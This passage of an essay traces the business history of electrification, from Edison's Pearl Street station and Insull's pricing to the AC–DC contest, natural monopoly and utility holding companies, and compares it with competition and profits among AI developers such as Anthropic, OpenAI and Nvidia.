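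In a later court case over the feeder design, Edison's side compared it with a tree layout for a district of 36 blocks and 8,640 lamps. The feeder design needed 128,739 pounds of copper instead of 803,250, which cut the copper cost per lamp from $23.24 to $3.72.

Edison soon saved more copper by adding a third wire. He put two 110-volt supplies in series, which gave 220 volts between the outer wires, and connected lamps between each outer wire and a shared middle wire. When both sides had the same number of lamps, the middle wire carried no current. The outer wires needed only a quarter of the original copper because they worked at twice the voltage, and a middle wire of the same thickness brought the total to three-eighths.

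### Pearl Street

The station at 257 Pearl Street began service on 4 September 1882. It had six steam-driven dynamos, each weighing about 27 tons and able to supply 1,200 lamps. In *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*, Sulzberger traces their design to an earlier machine by Werner Siemens. Edison's men had laid about 80,000 feet of conductors under the streets, stopping for the winter when the ground froze. The first time they ran two of the dynamos together, one drove the other as a motor, and the engines raced and stalled in turn until Edison and an assistant shut them down. Edison eventually had to replace the engines.

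On the first day the station served about 85 customers with 400 lamps. A year later, by Sulzberger's figures, it had 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps. The New York Times, one of the first customers, reported that nine people out of ten would not have noticed that its rooms had electric light, except that it was brighter and steadier than gas. Edison had aimed for this resemblance to gas, since his customers already knew what a lamp should do and cost.

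Edison's customers paid nothing until early 1883, while he made sure the supply was reliable. He then billed them using an electrolytic meter, in which a small, fixed share of the customer's current carried metal from one plate to another, and the change in weight measured the use. The banker J. P. Morgan, whose office was on the network, doubted the readings and had his clerks record the hours each lamp burned. For two months the bills were higher than their records implied, until Edison discovered that the janitor had been lighting ten lamps every night to clean by.

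The property, station and mains cost about $300,000. Interest, surveys, administration and licence fees brought the total to more than half a million dollars, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. Israel adds more than $200,000 for research and development up to the spring of 1881. Power Magazine reports billings of $9,102.45 for November 1883 and says the plant began to make a profit in 1884. At the November rate, annual billings would have been about $109,000, a quarter of the company's forecast for a full-sized station. Billings per lamp would have been about four-fifths of the forecast. The larger problem was that the station had fewer than a third of the expected lamps, though most of the mains had already been laid.

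### Factories, financiers and single buildings

No manufacturer made the sockets, switches, fuses, meters or underground cables that the system needed. The Edison Electric Light Company held the patents and sold licences, but its investors did not want to run factories. So Edison and his associates set up their own factories, partly funded by royalties from his earlier inventions. One made lamps, another dynamos and a third underground conductors, while Sigmund Bergmann, a former colleague, made the fittings.

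Edison agreed to supply the company with lamps at 40 cents each for the life of the patents. By his later account, a lamp cost him $1.10 to make in the first year, 70 cents in the second and about 50 in the third, and his total loss grew each year because sales were rising. In the fourth year the cost fell to 37 cents and he recovered all his earlier losses. The cost eventually reached 22 cents. Part of the saving came from machines that let ordinary labourers seal the filament into the glass. Edison had the machines built in secret and brought them in after the 80 skilled workers who did the job formed a union.

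Morgan and the Vanderbilt interests were among the backers of the Edison Electric Light Company. Brittain's *Electric Power and Light Industry* estimates that Morgan and other investment bankers spent half a million dollars before the system succeeded commercially. Their money paid for machinists, generators and glassblowing during a year when the lamp did not work. Edison took large risks too. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* quotes Samuel Insull, then his secretary, as later saying that Edison had "risked every penny of his personal fortune". But few inventors could have raised the bankers' share, and the business later needed so much more capital to grow that Edison eventually lost control of it.

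Edison's companies also sold complete plants for single buildings. A New York printing firm, Hinds, Ketcham & Company, bought one in January 1881, twenty months before Pearl Street opened. These plants required no permission to dig up streets and no copper wire outside the building, and the customer paid the full cost. In Chicago, the Western Edison company sold them from 1882, but its successor did not build a central station until 1887.

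These sales brought in money sooner than central stations could, but every hotel or factory with its own dynamo was one less customer for those stations. In *The electric city*, Platt (1991) describes several ways of supplying power that competed until the 1910s. He argues that the large central station became dominant because of business decisions, public policy and consumers' choices, not because the technology guaranteed it. Central stations had to become cheaper than a dynamo in the basement, and Insull did more than anyone to make them so.

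### Insull and the idle hours

Insull, an Englishman who had joined Edison at 22, left for Chicago in 1892 to run one of the city's power stations, of which PBS counts about 20. He knew that electricity was hard to store, so a company had to own enough machinery for its busiest half-hour and pay interest on all of it for the whole year. In an 1898 address, he told engineering students that interest was by far the largest part of the cost of electricity (*The Development Of The Central Station Part 2*, Scientific American Supplement).

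Demand at Insull's company peaked at about 12,000 horsepower at 4:30 p.m. on 20 December 1897, when shops, offices and streets all needed light. The peak lasted less than half an hour. Insull needed the whole plant for only about 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, and roughly half of it had to earn enough in little more than that time to cover a full year's interest on its cost.

He measured the problem by load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A customer whose use peaks at one kilowatt and averages 0.1 kilowatt has a load factor of 10 percent, and in a year uses as much electricity as one kilowatt running for 876 hours.

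Suppose each kilowatt of capacity costs the company $30 a year in interest and depreciation, and fuel and other running costs are two cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies these invented costs to the load factors in Insull's address.

| Customer | Load factor | Equivalent hours at peak use per year | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office building | 3.7% | 324 | 11.3 cents |
| Small clothing or fancy-goods shop | 7% | 613 | 6.9 cents |
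| Saloon open by day | 16% | 1,402 | 4.1 cents |
| Café or lunch counter | 20% | 1,752 | 3.7 cents |
| Large dry-goods store | 25% | 2,190 | 3.4 cents |
| Motors and other power | 35% | 3,066 | 3.0 cents |
| All-night restaurant | 48% | 4,205 | 2.7 cents |

The office building costs a little over four times as much to serve as the restaurant. Insull gave the same ratio for his actual costs in *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3* (Scientific American Supplement). A flat price would have overcharged the restaurant and undercharged the offices, and the restaurant could have bought its own dynamo instead.

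A new customer who used power only when the plant stood idle would add nothing to the $30. For example, a station with 1,000 kilowatts of capacity that serves only offices might sell 324,000 kilowatt-hours a year at a cost of 11.3 cents each. If it also sells a million kilowatt-hours a year to daytime customers who stop before the evening peak, it needs more coal but no more machinery, and its average cost falls to 4.3 cents. The company could sell the daytime power at four cents and still cut the offices' price.

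Edison's managers already had the same idea. Eaton's *Report from Edison Electric Illuminating Co (New York)*, from December 1884, described selling electric fans to increase the use of current in summer, when customers needed less light. Insull turned the idea into a pricing policy. On a visit to Brighton, England, in 1894, he saw closed shops with all their lights burning and learned that the local company charged each customer for peak demand as well as total use.

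In his address, Insull compared three kinds of tariff. Some companies gave a discount when each connected lamp brought in enough money, but this discouraged customers from installing more lamps. Others charged less at certain hours, using a meter with two dials. Insull thought it fairest to record each customer's highest demand in the month, then charge full price for a set number of hours at that level and much less for everything beyond it. With a 30-hour allowance, a shop whose demand peaked at one kilowatt would pay full price for its first 30 kilowatt-hours. Leaving the window lit after closing would then cost very little extra.

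This tariff was an imprecise way to fill the station's idle hours, because it measured each customer's peak and not the station's. A bakery that used most of its current at three in the morning paid for a peak that cost the company almost nothing. The two-dial meter handled that case better. But the tariff Insull favoured gave the lowest average prices to customers with long, steady use, who were also the most likely to find it worthwhile to run their own plant. It helped him compete for them whether or not they used power outside the station's peak hours.

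Chicago's load factor was 48 percent on the peak day in December and almost 60 percent on 2 May 1898. Insull told the students that if he could raise the December figure to the May level, the company could probably make more money at a lower price. He later won contracts to supply the city's transit companies, which used power through the day. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, he undercut his competitors with low rates and marketing, and within ten years had a virtual monopoly on central-station service in the city.

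Lower prices came from better machinery as well as better use of it. In 1903 Insull's company installed a 5,000-kilowatt steam turbine, which it had replaced with a 12,000-kilowatt one by 1909. Larger turbines burned less fuel per unit of electricity but paid off only for a company with enough customers, so low prices and large turbines reinforced each other. According to Brittain, the average household price in the United States fell from 16.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.3 cents in 1964.

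This advantage was harder to copy than a lamp. A competitor could read Insull's speech and buy the same turbine, but it would have had to lay a second set of mains and then run its plant well below capacity while it looked for customers. The protection was local, however, and Insull's position in Chicago gave him no hold over customers in Berlin or London.

### Who deserves the credit

The historian Thomas Hughes called people like Edison and Insull system builders. His *Networks of Power* (1983), which Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises, follows electrification from the inventions of the 1880s to the organisations that made them work, and gives politics and society a large part in the outcome. In *American Genesis*, Hughes counts mines, factories, banks and brokerage houses, as well as machines, as parts of such systems.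 The builders, many of them engineers, managers or financiers rather than inventors, shared a drive to "order, centralize, control, and expand" what they ran. Hughes looked for the "reverse salient", the component that had fallen behind and was holding the system back, which was the filament for Edison in 1879 and idle plant for Insull.

Thirty years before *Networks of Power*, the economic historian Harold Passer described Edison as an engineer-entrepreneur, for whom technical and commercial decisions were inseparable. The copper calculation fits that description well, but it can make the work look more orderly than it was. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel went through the laboratory's notebooks and letters for their study of the lamp. In its introduction, *History and Invention*, they call Edison's search "a bold, even foolhardy, plunge into the unknown", guided at first by overconfidence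 and a few half-formed ideas. They reject the popular images of him as a tinkerer who tried thousands of materials until something glowed and as a modern research manager who planned a whole system in advance.

Invention & Technology says Edison's laboratory records contain no evidence of the forty-hour lamp that electric companies long celebrated as an achievement of 21 October 1879. Edison treated the cotton thread he tested that night as the start of another line of experiments, and a commercial lamp took one more year.

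Another objection to the heroic story of Edison is that it leaves out nearly everyone else. Upton did much of the mathematics, Batchelor made lamps, and John Kruesi managed production of the underground conductors. The staff grew from about fifteen to as many as sixty in 1880. Morgan's group paid wages through months of failure. Earlier inventors had supplied the dynamo, the vacuum pump and decades of experience with lamps that did not last.

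Edison was not a lone inventor, but Friedel and Israel find no evidence that any of his rivals had more than a portion of the system that came out of Menlo Park. Swan had a lamp, Siemens had dynamos and the gas companies had the customers. Edison's distinctive contribution was to make the parts work together at a price that could compete with gas. He needed the team and the bankers to do this, and it gave him a lead in a new business.

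### Who plays Edison in AI

In AI, too, the inventors and the commercialisers have been different. Google's researchers devised the transformer network, but in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first transformer-based chatbot to reach a mass audience. People who accept the comparison with Edison still disagree about which companies it fits.

An August 2025 Semafor column compares Edison to companies that already have customers. It argues that Edison "invented the business of electricity", and that language models may become interchangeable, like electrons. The largest fortunes would then go to firms such as Salesforce, whose software thousands of businesses already use, and to Microsoft and Alphabet, which can build AI into their products. The column cites a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, who advises technology executives to assume that good models will eventually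 be cheap. If he is right, companies that depend on selling access to a model are in a weak position.

The historical half of this argument is weak. Edison designed the generators, made the lamps, laid the mains and read the meters, rather than building a service on current bought from somebody else. That makes him more like a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day and also sells products that run on them. OpenAI gave ChatGPT away at first, much as Edison supplied free light for his first few months. Salesforce resembles an established gas company that adds electric light for its existing customers. Gas companies had that chance in 1880 and did not take it, though many later merged with electric companies.

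Frontier developers also face Insull's problem, because their chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering half-price processing for requests that could wait up to 24 hours, which is a way to fill idle capacity. But a software company can switch to another developer with fairly small changes to its code, whereas a Chicago shop could buy electricity only from the mains in its street. This ease of switching supports the Semafor column's prediction that models will be cheap, even if its account of Edison is wrong.

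Revenue figures from early 2026 showed the frontier developers ahead. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic reported an annualised rate of $14 billion in February. Salesforce already had thousands of business customers but had not yet built an AI business of comparable size. That same month, it put annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its line of AI agents, at about $800 million, or roughly 2 percent of the company's sales.

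But much of the developers' revenue came from applications such as ChatGPT. Anthropic attributed more than $2.5 billion of its annual revenue rate to Claude Code, a programming tool. Cursor, a coding tool that started out on other companies' models, had reportedly passed $2 billion a year in revenue by March. Its growth is the best evidence here that a firm can win customers without a frontier model of its own. Cursor paid some of that money to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold competing tools, so adding its revenue to theirs counts some dollars twice.

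None of these figures is profit. Application companies pay for models, and developers pay for chips, power and training their next models. Edison's lamp factory lost the most money in its third year, when its sales were growing fast, and became profitable only when the cost of a lamp fell below 40 cents.

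## Competing standards, mergers and profits

Edison's lamp factory became profitable, but he did not control the business for long. In 1892 the directors of Edison General Electric merged the company with a competitor against his advice, and the merged company dropped his name. By then his rivals were winning customers with alternating current, which he had tried to persuade legislatures to restrict. The industry still made a few manufacturers rich for most of a century and gave local supply companies markets that almost nobody else could enter.

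### Direct against alternating current

Edison soon lost customers because direct current had a short range. Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, describes New Yorkers uptown from Pearl Street who wanted electric light but could not get it. The three-wire system helped, but Millard estimates that it never extended the range beyond about six miles. The price of copper also doubled between 1886 and 1888, from 10 to 20 cents a pound, after a French syndicate cornered the market.

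By the end of 1884, Edison's companies had installed 378 plants in single buildings but only 18 central stations, according to *Edison contre Westinghouse* (Corbel, 2005). Few towns had therefore committed to direct current when a competing system came on sale.

George Westinghouse had made his fortune from railway safety equipment and at first planned to sell direct-current systems like everyone else's. He changed his mind in 1885, when he learned about the transformer. After Stanley's trial at Great Barrington, the company supplied its first customer, a shop in Buffalo, in November 1886. By the end of 1887 it had orders for 68 alternating-current stations, and Thomson-Houston, a Massachusetts firm known for arc lighting, had orders for 22 more. Edison counted 121 stations built or on order, after more than five years of selling them. These counts don't measure the stations' size, and some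 of the 90 alternating-current stations had not been built, but Edison's head start had shrunk quickly. Westinghouse sued Thomson-Houston over the transformer, then let it continue for a royalty of two dollars per horsepower.

Alternating current suited suburbs and small towns, where customers were too scattered for Edison's mains. In 1887 it still lacked a meter and a good motor. Westinghouse began installing meters in 1888. Tesla's motor appeared the same year, but Westinghouse's engineers needed several more years to turn it into a product that worked on their circuits.

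Edison told the financier Henry Villard that alternating current was "not worth the attention of practical men". He suspected that transformers wasted too much energy, and he thought that high voltages would kill people. After a series of fatal accidents in 1888 and 1889, people began to listen to him.

Edison's company had already published an 84-page pamphlet entitled *Warning!* in February 1888. The engineer Harold Brown killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory to show how dangerous it was. Brown and Edison also encouraged New York State to adopt alternating current for its new electric chair, and Brown obtained Westinghouse generators for it against the company's wishes. The state used one to execute William Kemmler in August 1890. Edison wanted a legal limit on voltage, which would have crippled his competitors but also harmed the many companies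 that lit streets with high-voltage arc lamps. By Corbel's account, Virginia was the first state to refuse him, at the end of 1889.

McKenzie blames Edison's downfall on his belief in his own technology. The economic historian Paul David argued more charitably that Edison was short of capital, already meant to leave the industry and needed to keep up the value of his companies until he could sell them. Millard's evidence gives David some support. It shows that electrical companies in the 1890s made their money from streetcars and crowded city centres, and that direct current served both well.

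Two contracts helped alternating current gain acceptance. Westinghouse lit the 1893 Chicago world's fair with it after bidding $399,000 against General Electric's $554,000. The same year, he won the order for the generators at Niagara Falls, ten machines of 5,000 horsepower each by McKenzie's count. Edison had also submitted a plan for Niagara. Current from the falls reached Buffalo, some 25 miles away, in November 1896.

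Corbel thinks alternating current had already won by the time of the fair, before its demonstration at Niagara. Engineers may have been persuaded by then, but sales took longer. Millard went through British, German and American trade journals and found that alternating current had little effect on commercial supply until the late 1890s.

### The rotary converter

Even Niagara's largest customers converted its alternating current into direct current. Buffalo's streetcar company needed direct current at about 600 volts for its motors, and the city's lighting company needed it at 220 volts for its lamps. Early alternating-current motors were unsuitable for streetcars and lifts because they were hard to start under a heavy load and their speed was hard to control.

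The rotary converter joined the alternating-current and direct-current systems. The coils of any dynamo produce alternating current, because each coil passes a north magnetic pole and then a south one. In a direct-current dynamo, a commutator (a ring split into segments) swaps the connections at every reversal, so the current always leaves in the same direction. A rotary converter has a commutator on one end of its shaft and plain sliding rings on the other. Alternating current enters through the rings and turns the machine as a motor, and direct current comes off the commutator. Greenberg, in *Rotary Converter Power Technology*, describes it as a combined motor and generator that turns no load and needs no engine.

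David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call the rotary converter a gateway technology, meaning a device that connects otherwise incompatible parts of a network. They argue that the converter strongly influenced how alternating current spread and replaced direct current in America between 1890 and 1910.

Converters allowed a company with a direct-current network downtown to switch to alternating-current generation without replacing its customers' motors. The company could shut down the steam engines in its small, expensive stations, put converters in the same buildings and feed them from one large alternating-current plant on a riverbank, where coal and water were easy to get. Customers might not have noticed the change. Without converters, the company would have had to keep the old stations or replace the motors.

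The converter made it cheap to switch standards, but it also favoured alternating current in the long run. Once a company generated alternating current, it had little reason to connect new districts any other way, so its direct-current network stopped growing and slowly wore out. According to Millard, mixed systems dominated in the early twentieth century. New York's utility disconnected its last direct-current customer in November 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened. It is hard to say how much the converter contributed to this shift, because the largest maker of direct-current equipment also began selling alternating-current systems in 1892.

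Incompatible standards lasted longer where conversion was expensive. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan still has a separate grid for each frequency. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, western Japan could send the east only about a gigawatt of power, because the converters between the grids could carry no more.

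*Economic Impacts of Deployments of Major Infrastructure* warns, in its discussion of general-purpose technologies, that contests like this can tip towards a single standard, even an inferior one. Alternating current was probably the better choice for large networks in 1900. Direct current has survived inside equipment, and GE's *Edison’s Last Laugh?* (2014) points out that virtually all computers and phones run on it. But the success of alternating current did not give Westinghouse control of the industry, because his competitors could supply it too.

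### General Electric and its rivals

Edison General Electric had combined Edison's companies in 1889, which left him with about a tenth of the shares. The company was strong in lamps and direct current. Thomson-Houston was strong in arc lighting, streetcars and alternating current, and made more profit on similar sales. Each held patents the other needed, so neither could sell a complete system without risking a lawsuit. J. P. Morgan and other financiers merged them in 1892 as General Electric. Charles Coffin of Thomson-Houston became president, and the new company sold equipment for both kinds of current from the start.

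Edison sold his shares over the following years and lost most of the money trying to extract iron from low-grade ore in New Jersey. General Electric nearly failed in its second year. It had accepted the shares and bonds of local lighting companies as payment for machinery, and in the panic of 1893 hardly anyone would buy them.

General Electric and Westinghouse were also spending heavily on patent suits, with about 300 under way by 1896. That March they agreed to license most of their patents to each other for fifteen years. The agreement allotted 62.5 percent of the business under those patents to General Electric and 37.5 percent to Westinghouse, and a firm that exceeded its share had to pay a royalty. The two companies still competed for orders, but any newcomer now had to find a way around both firms' patents.

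General Electric's lamp business shows how a company can use later inventions, including other people's, to keep its position and profits after its first patents expire. Edison started the business, but his American lamp patent expired in 1894. General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900, bought the rights to European tungsten lamps and then patented a method of drawing tungsten into fine wire. It licensed Westinghouse and several smaller firms to make the new lamps and set the price at which Westinghouse could sell them, an arrangement the Supreme Court allowed in 1926. According to figures in that case, General Electric had 69 percent of the American lamp business in the early 1920s and Westinghouse had 16 percent.

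The founders fared worse than the companies. George Westinghouse lost control of his company in the panic of 1907. By McKenzie's account, Tesla had earlier torn up his royalty agreement to save the firm. The firm then bought his patents outright for $216,000, far less than his motor earned its manufacturers.

Germany also ended up with two leading firms, Siemens and AEG. Siemens had been making telegraph equipment since the 1840s. AEG began as an Edison licensee. Its early agreements with Siemens obliged it to buy heavy machinery from its larger competitor, but it gradually bought its way out of these agreements. A slump in 1901 then weakened the smaller German manufacturers. Siemens combined its power-engineering business with Schuckert's in 1903, and AEG took over Union, which used Thomson-Houston's technology, in 1904. In 1919 the two rivals put their lamp factories into a joint company,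 Osram.

These positions lasted a long time, but not for ever. AEG closed in 1996. Westinghouse bought the broadcaster CBS in 1995 and renamed itself CBS in 1997. General Electric finished splitting into three companies in 2024, but Siemens still trades under its founder's name.

Electrical manufacturing supported a few large firms because a big generator took years to design and required an expensive factory to build. A company that sold many generators could spread those costs, and its customers could expect it to still be in business when a machine needed repair. But one factory could serve several countries, so a city unhappy with General Electric's price could get a quote from Westinghouse or AEG. Households could not choose which company supplied their electricity.

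### Why local supply became a monopoly

Any competitor needed its own mains, which raised the total cost of supplying everyone. Suppose the mains in a district cost $10,000 a year in interest and upkeep and could serve all 500 households. One company would need $20 a year from each household to cover that cost. Two companies, each with its own mains and 250 customers, would need $40. Because connecting a new customer to an existing main costs little, they would probably cut prices to win customers until one failed or sold out to the other. Economists call a market in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two a natural monopoly.

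Insull understood that customers would not tolerate an unrestrained monopoly for long. As president of the industry's trade association in 1898, he proposed that states should give each company an exclusive territory and set its prices. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, but without it cities would probably take over the business, as some already had. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, and most other states followed. Stern (2017) traces the regulation of network industries in general to governments' worries about supply and prices.

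A commission would typically let a company charge enough to cover its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. A company with running costs of $2 million, $10 million invested and an allowed return of 7 percent could collect $2.7 million a year. If a better turbine later cut its running costs by $300,000, the commission could eventually lower its prices so that it collected $2.4 million. Customers therefore received much of the gain from new technology, even though the company had no competitors.

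Some economists think the industry wanted regulation mainly to protect itself. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the states which regulated first had lower electricity prices and profits than the others before regulation, and that their prices rose afterwards. This suggests that competition had been working better than Insull claimed. It doesn't refute the argument about mains, because prices can be low during a price war that neither company can sustain.

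Politics also determined how large a local monopoly could become. In 1888 the English engineer Sebastian Ferranti began building a station at Deptford, outside London, that was meant to transmit current at 10,000 volts and supply a million lamps. Millard explains that London's local authorities preferred their own small, inefficient stations, which denied Ferranti the market he needed. Insull found a more welcoming city, but he too could expand only where local governments let him.

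### Holding companies and the crash

State commissions controlled what a local company charged, but they had little power over an out-of-state holding company that owned its shares. Such a holding company could borrow more cheaply and employ better engineers than a small-town utility could, which is partly why Insull founded Middle West Utilities in 1912. During the 1920s, promoters stacked holding companies on top of one another, which let them control a great deal of property with very little money.

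Suppose a local company has $100 million of capital. Bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed 5 percent, supply $75 million, and voting shares supply the other $25 million. A holding company can control it by buying half the voting shares for $12.5 million. If the holding company raises that money in the same proportions, its own voting shares are worth about $3.1 million, and a second holding company can buy half of those for about $1.6 million. If the second holding company is financed the same way, an investor can control the whole structure by buying half of its voting shares for less than $200,000.

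The fixed payments also magnify gains and losses. The table shows the return on each company's voting shares in a good year and in a year when the local company earns 25% less.

| Company | Local company earns $6 million | Local company earns $4.5 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Local electricity company | 9% | 3% |
| First holding company | 21% | None; $94,000 short of its fixed payments |
| Second holding company | 69% | None; no income at all |

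By 1932 eight holding-company groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business in the United States. Insull had put two more investment companies on top of his own group, partly to prevent the financier Cyrus Eaton from taking control, and in 1930 he borrowed heavily to buy Eaton's shares, pledging shares in his own companies as security. As their price fell, the banks demanded more shares until he had none left. Middle West and both investment companies went into receivership in April 1932. Insull's employees had sold the shares widely to customers, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money. He fled to Europe, came back under arrest in 1934, and was acquitted in all his trials.

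Fifty-three holding companies with about $1.7 billion in securities went into bankruptcy or receivership between 1929 and 1936. Most of the local companies they owned kept running, because people went on using electric light through the Depression. An investor in 1929 could therefore have been right about the future of electricity and still have lost everything by owning shares in a holding company instead of a local one. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up the holding-company pyramids and limited most groups to a single connected system.

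### Will one company take the AI market?

Jason Furman told Sweet that AI companies' valuations and spending resemble those of firms in a "winner-take-most" contest, like Google in search or Meta in social networking. He doubts that AI will work the same way, though he calls the outcome an open question. Social networks have a strong network effect, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people join. Anyone whose friends were on Facebook needed to be there too. A person who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between them has so far been fairly easy.

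His argument rules out network effects as a cause of monopoly, but Insull's electricity company in Chicago became a monopoly for a different reason. A shop gained almost nothing directly from its neighbour's having electric light, but each additional customer helped to pay for the same mains and generators. So the costs of AI matter as much as its network effects in judging whether it will become a monopoly.

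Those costs partly resemble Insull's. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with more customers can charge each of them less. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million paying customers needs $100 from each, and one with 10 million needs $1,000. But AI companies do not have to dig up streets to reach customers, because several of them can use the same internet connection. A smaller company can also start from an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train. Arbel and Tokson cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI does not lend itself to natural monopoly, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

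AI also has cheap equivalents of the rotary converter. Models accept instructions in ordinary language, and many developers have copied the request format of OpenAI's service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside data and tools, and within six months OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. A customer who changes models may need to rewrite and retest instructions, but that is far less work than replacing a factory's motors. Like Westinghouse, Anthropic got its standard accepted without gaining control over its competitors.

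The leading models also change places often. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Customers also move between companies. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which in April put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time.

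Arbel and Tokson see the monthly reshuffling of rankings as a reason not to invest too much in being first. The reshuffling shows that no single developer has taken a lasting lead, but it is much weaker evidence that the market is open to everyone, because the same few American companies have mostly held the very top places. Similarly, General Electric and Westinghouse took contracts from each other for decades, and no third American manufacturer grew to match them.

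### What could protect the leaders

Money is the most obvious barrier to a new competitor. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* estimates that three of Anthropic's contracts for computing power commit it to about $145 billion. One of them, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Very few companies could sign contracts this large, but the contracts also put those that do at risk. Customers pay Anthropic for what they use, so its income could fall while much of its computing bill stayed the same. Utility holding companies had the same problem with their bonds. The SpaceX contract is less dangerous than its total suggests, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

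Chips are also scarce, and large customers can reserve them years ahead. Nvidia's own commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A developer that orders late may have a good model but no chips to run it on, as happened to Moonshot in July. The advantage of reserving early will last only as long as the shortage does. High copper prices hurt Edison more than Westinghouse for about two years, and then prices fell.

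A popular developer can also learn from its users by seeing which answers they reject and which tasks its models fail, and by training on their conversations where its terms allow. If that improves the product enough to attract more users, AI has an indirect network effect that Furman's comparison with Facebook leaves out. An assistant that remembers years of someone's work is also harder to give up. Nobody outside the companies can measure how large these advantages are. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data, and Chinese developers have come within months of the leaders without access to the leaders' user conversations, though distillation has given some of them a substitute.

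The last protection is the customer relationship. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its clients' work that leaving would be almost impossible. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses, and the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 in early April, according to Futurum Group. PitchBook estimates in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that existing customers spend at least 40 percent more each year. It considers such revenue safer than revenue from consumers, who return only out of habit.

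However, growth in spending does not prove that customers are locked in. A company may spend more on Claude because it finds more uses for it, while also buying from OpenAI. Larger bills also give it a stronger reason to look for something cheaper. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A customer spending that much can afford extensive rewriting to switch to another supplier.

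### Where the profits are

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, raising the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion at the time, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion.

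The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.26 billion. The net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Operations generated $6.6 billion in cash. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and took in about $17 billion in revenue. Computing spending was therefore 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Computing spending includes research and training, so the cost of serving customers alone was lower.

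Nvidia is already making large profits from the same boom. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 93 percent of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. That profit was nearly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, so chips, assembly and other direct costs took about 25 cents of each dollar of sales.

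Investors nevertheless pay much more for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of Nvidia's. On the day of the listing, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and Nvidia about eight times. Part of the difference is due to Anthropic's growth, from $14 billion of annualised revenue in February to about $68 billion by the third quarter. If investors eventually value Anthropic as they valued Nvidia that day, at about 14 times annual profit, it will need roughly $125 billion in annual profit to justify $1.75 trillion, which is nearly twice its current annualised revenue. It could reach that profit without becoming a monopoly if the market grew large enough for several such companies, but it would also need to keep its prices well above its costs while they competed with it.

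Nvidia most closely resembles General Electric, which sold machinery to utilities whether or not the utilities' shareholders did well. But Nvidia's high margins give its customers a strong reason to find alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from all three companies. Nvidia has also begun to finance its customers, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If AI developers cannot earn enough to pay for the computing they have ordered, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investments, as General Electric did in 1893.

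## Why factories took forty years to gain

The factories that bought motors from General Electric and Westinghouse gained little from them at first. Motors probably began driving factory machinery in 1883, but American manufacturing became much more productive only in the 1920s. Devine (1983) showed in *From Shafts to Wires* that manufacturers tried three ways of using motors in between, and that the most valuable required them to redesign the factory.

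### Four factory layouts

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and engineers estimated that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Workers filled the oilers and shortened belts that had stretched. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

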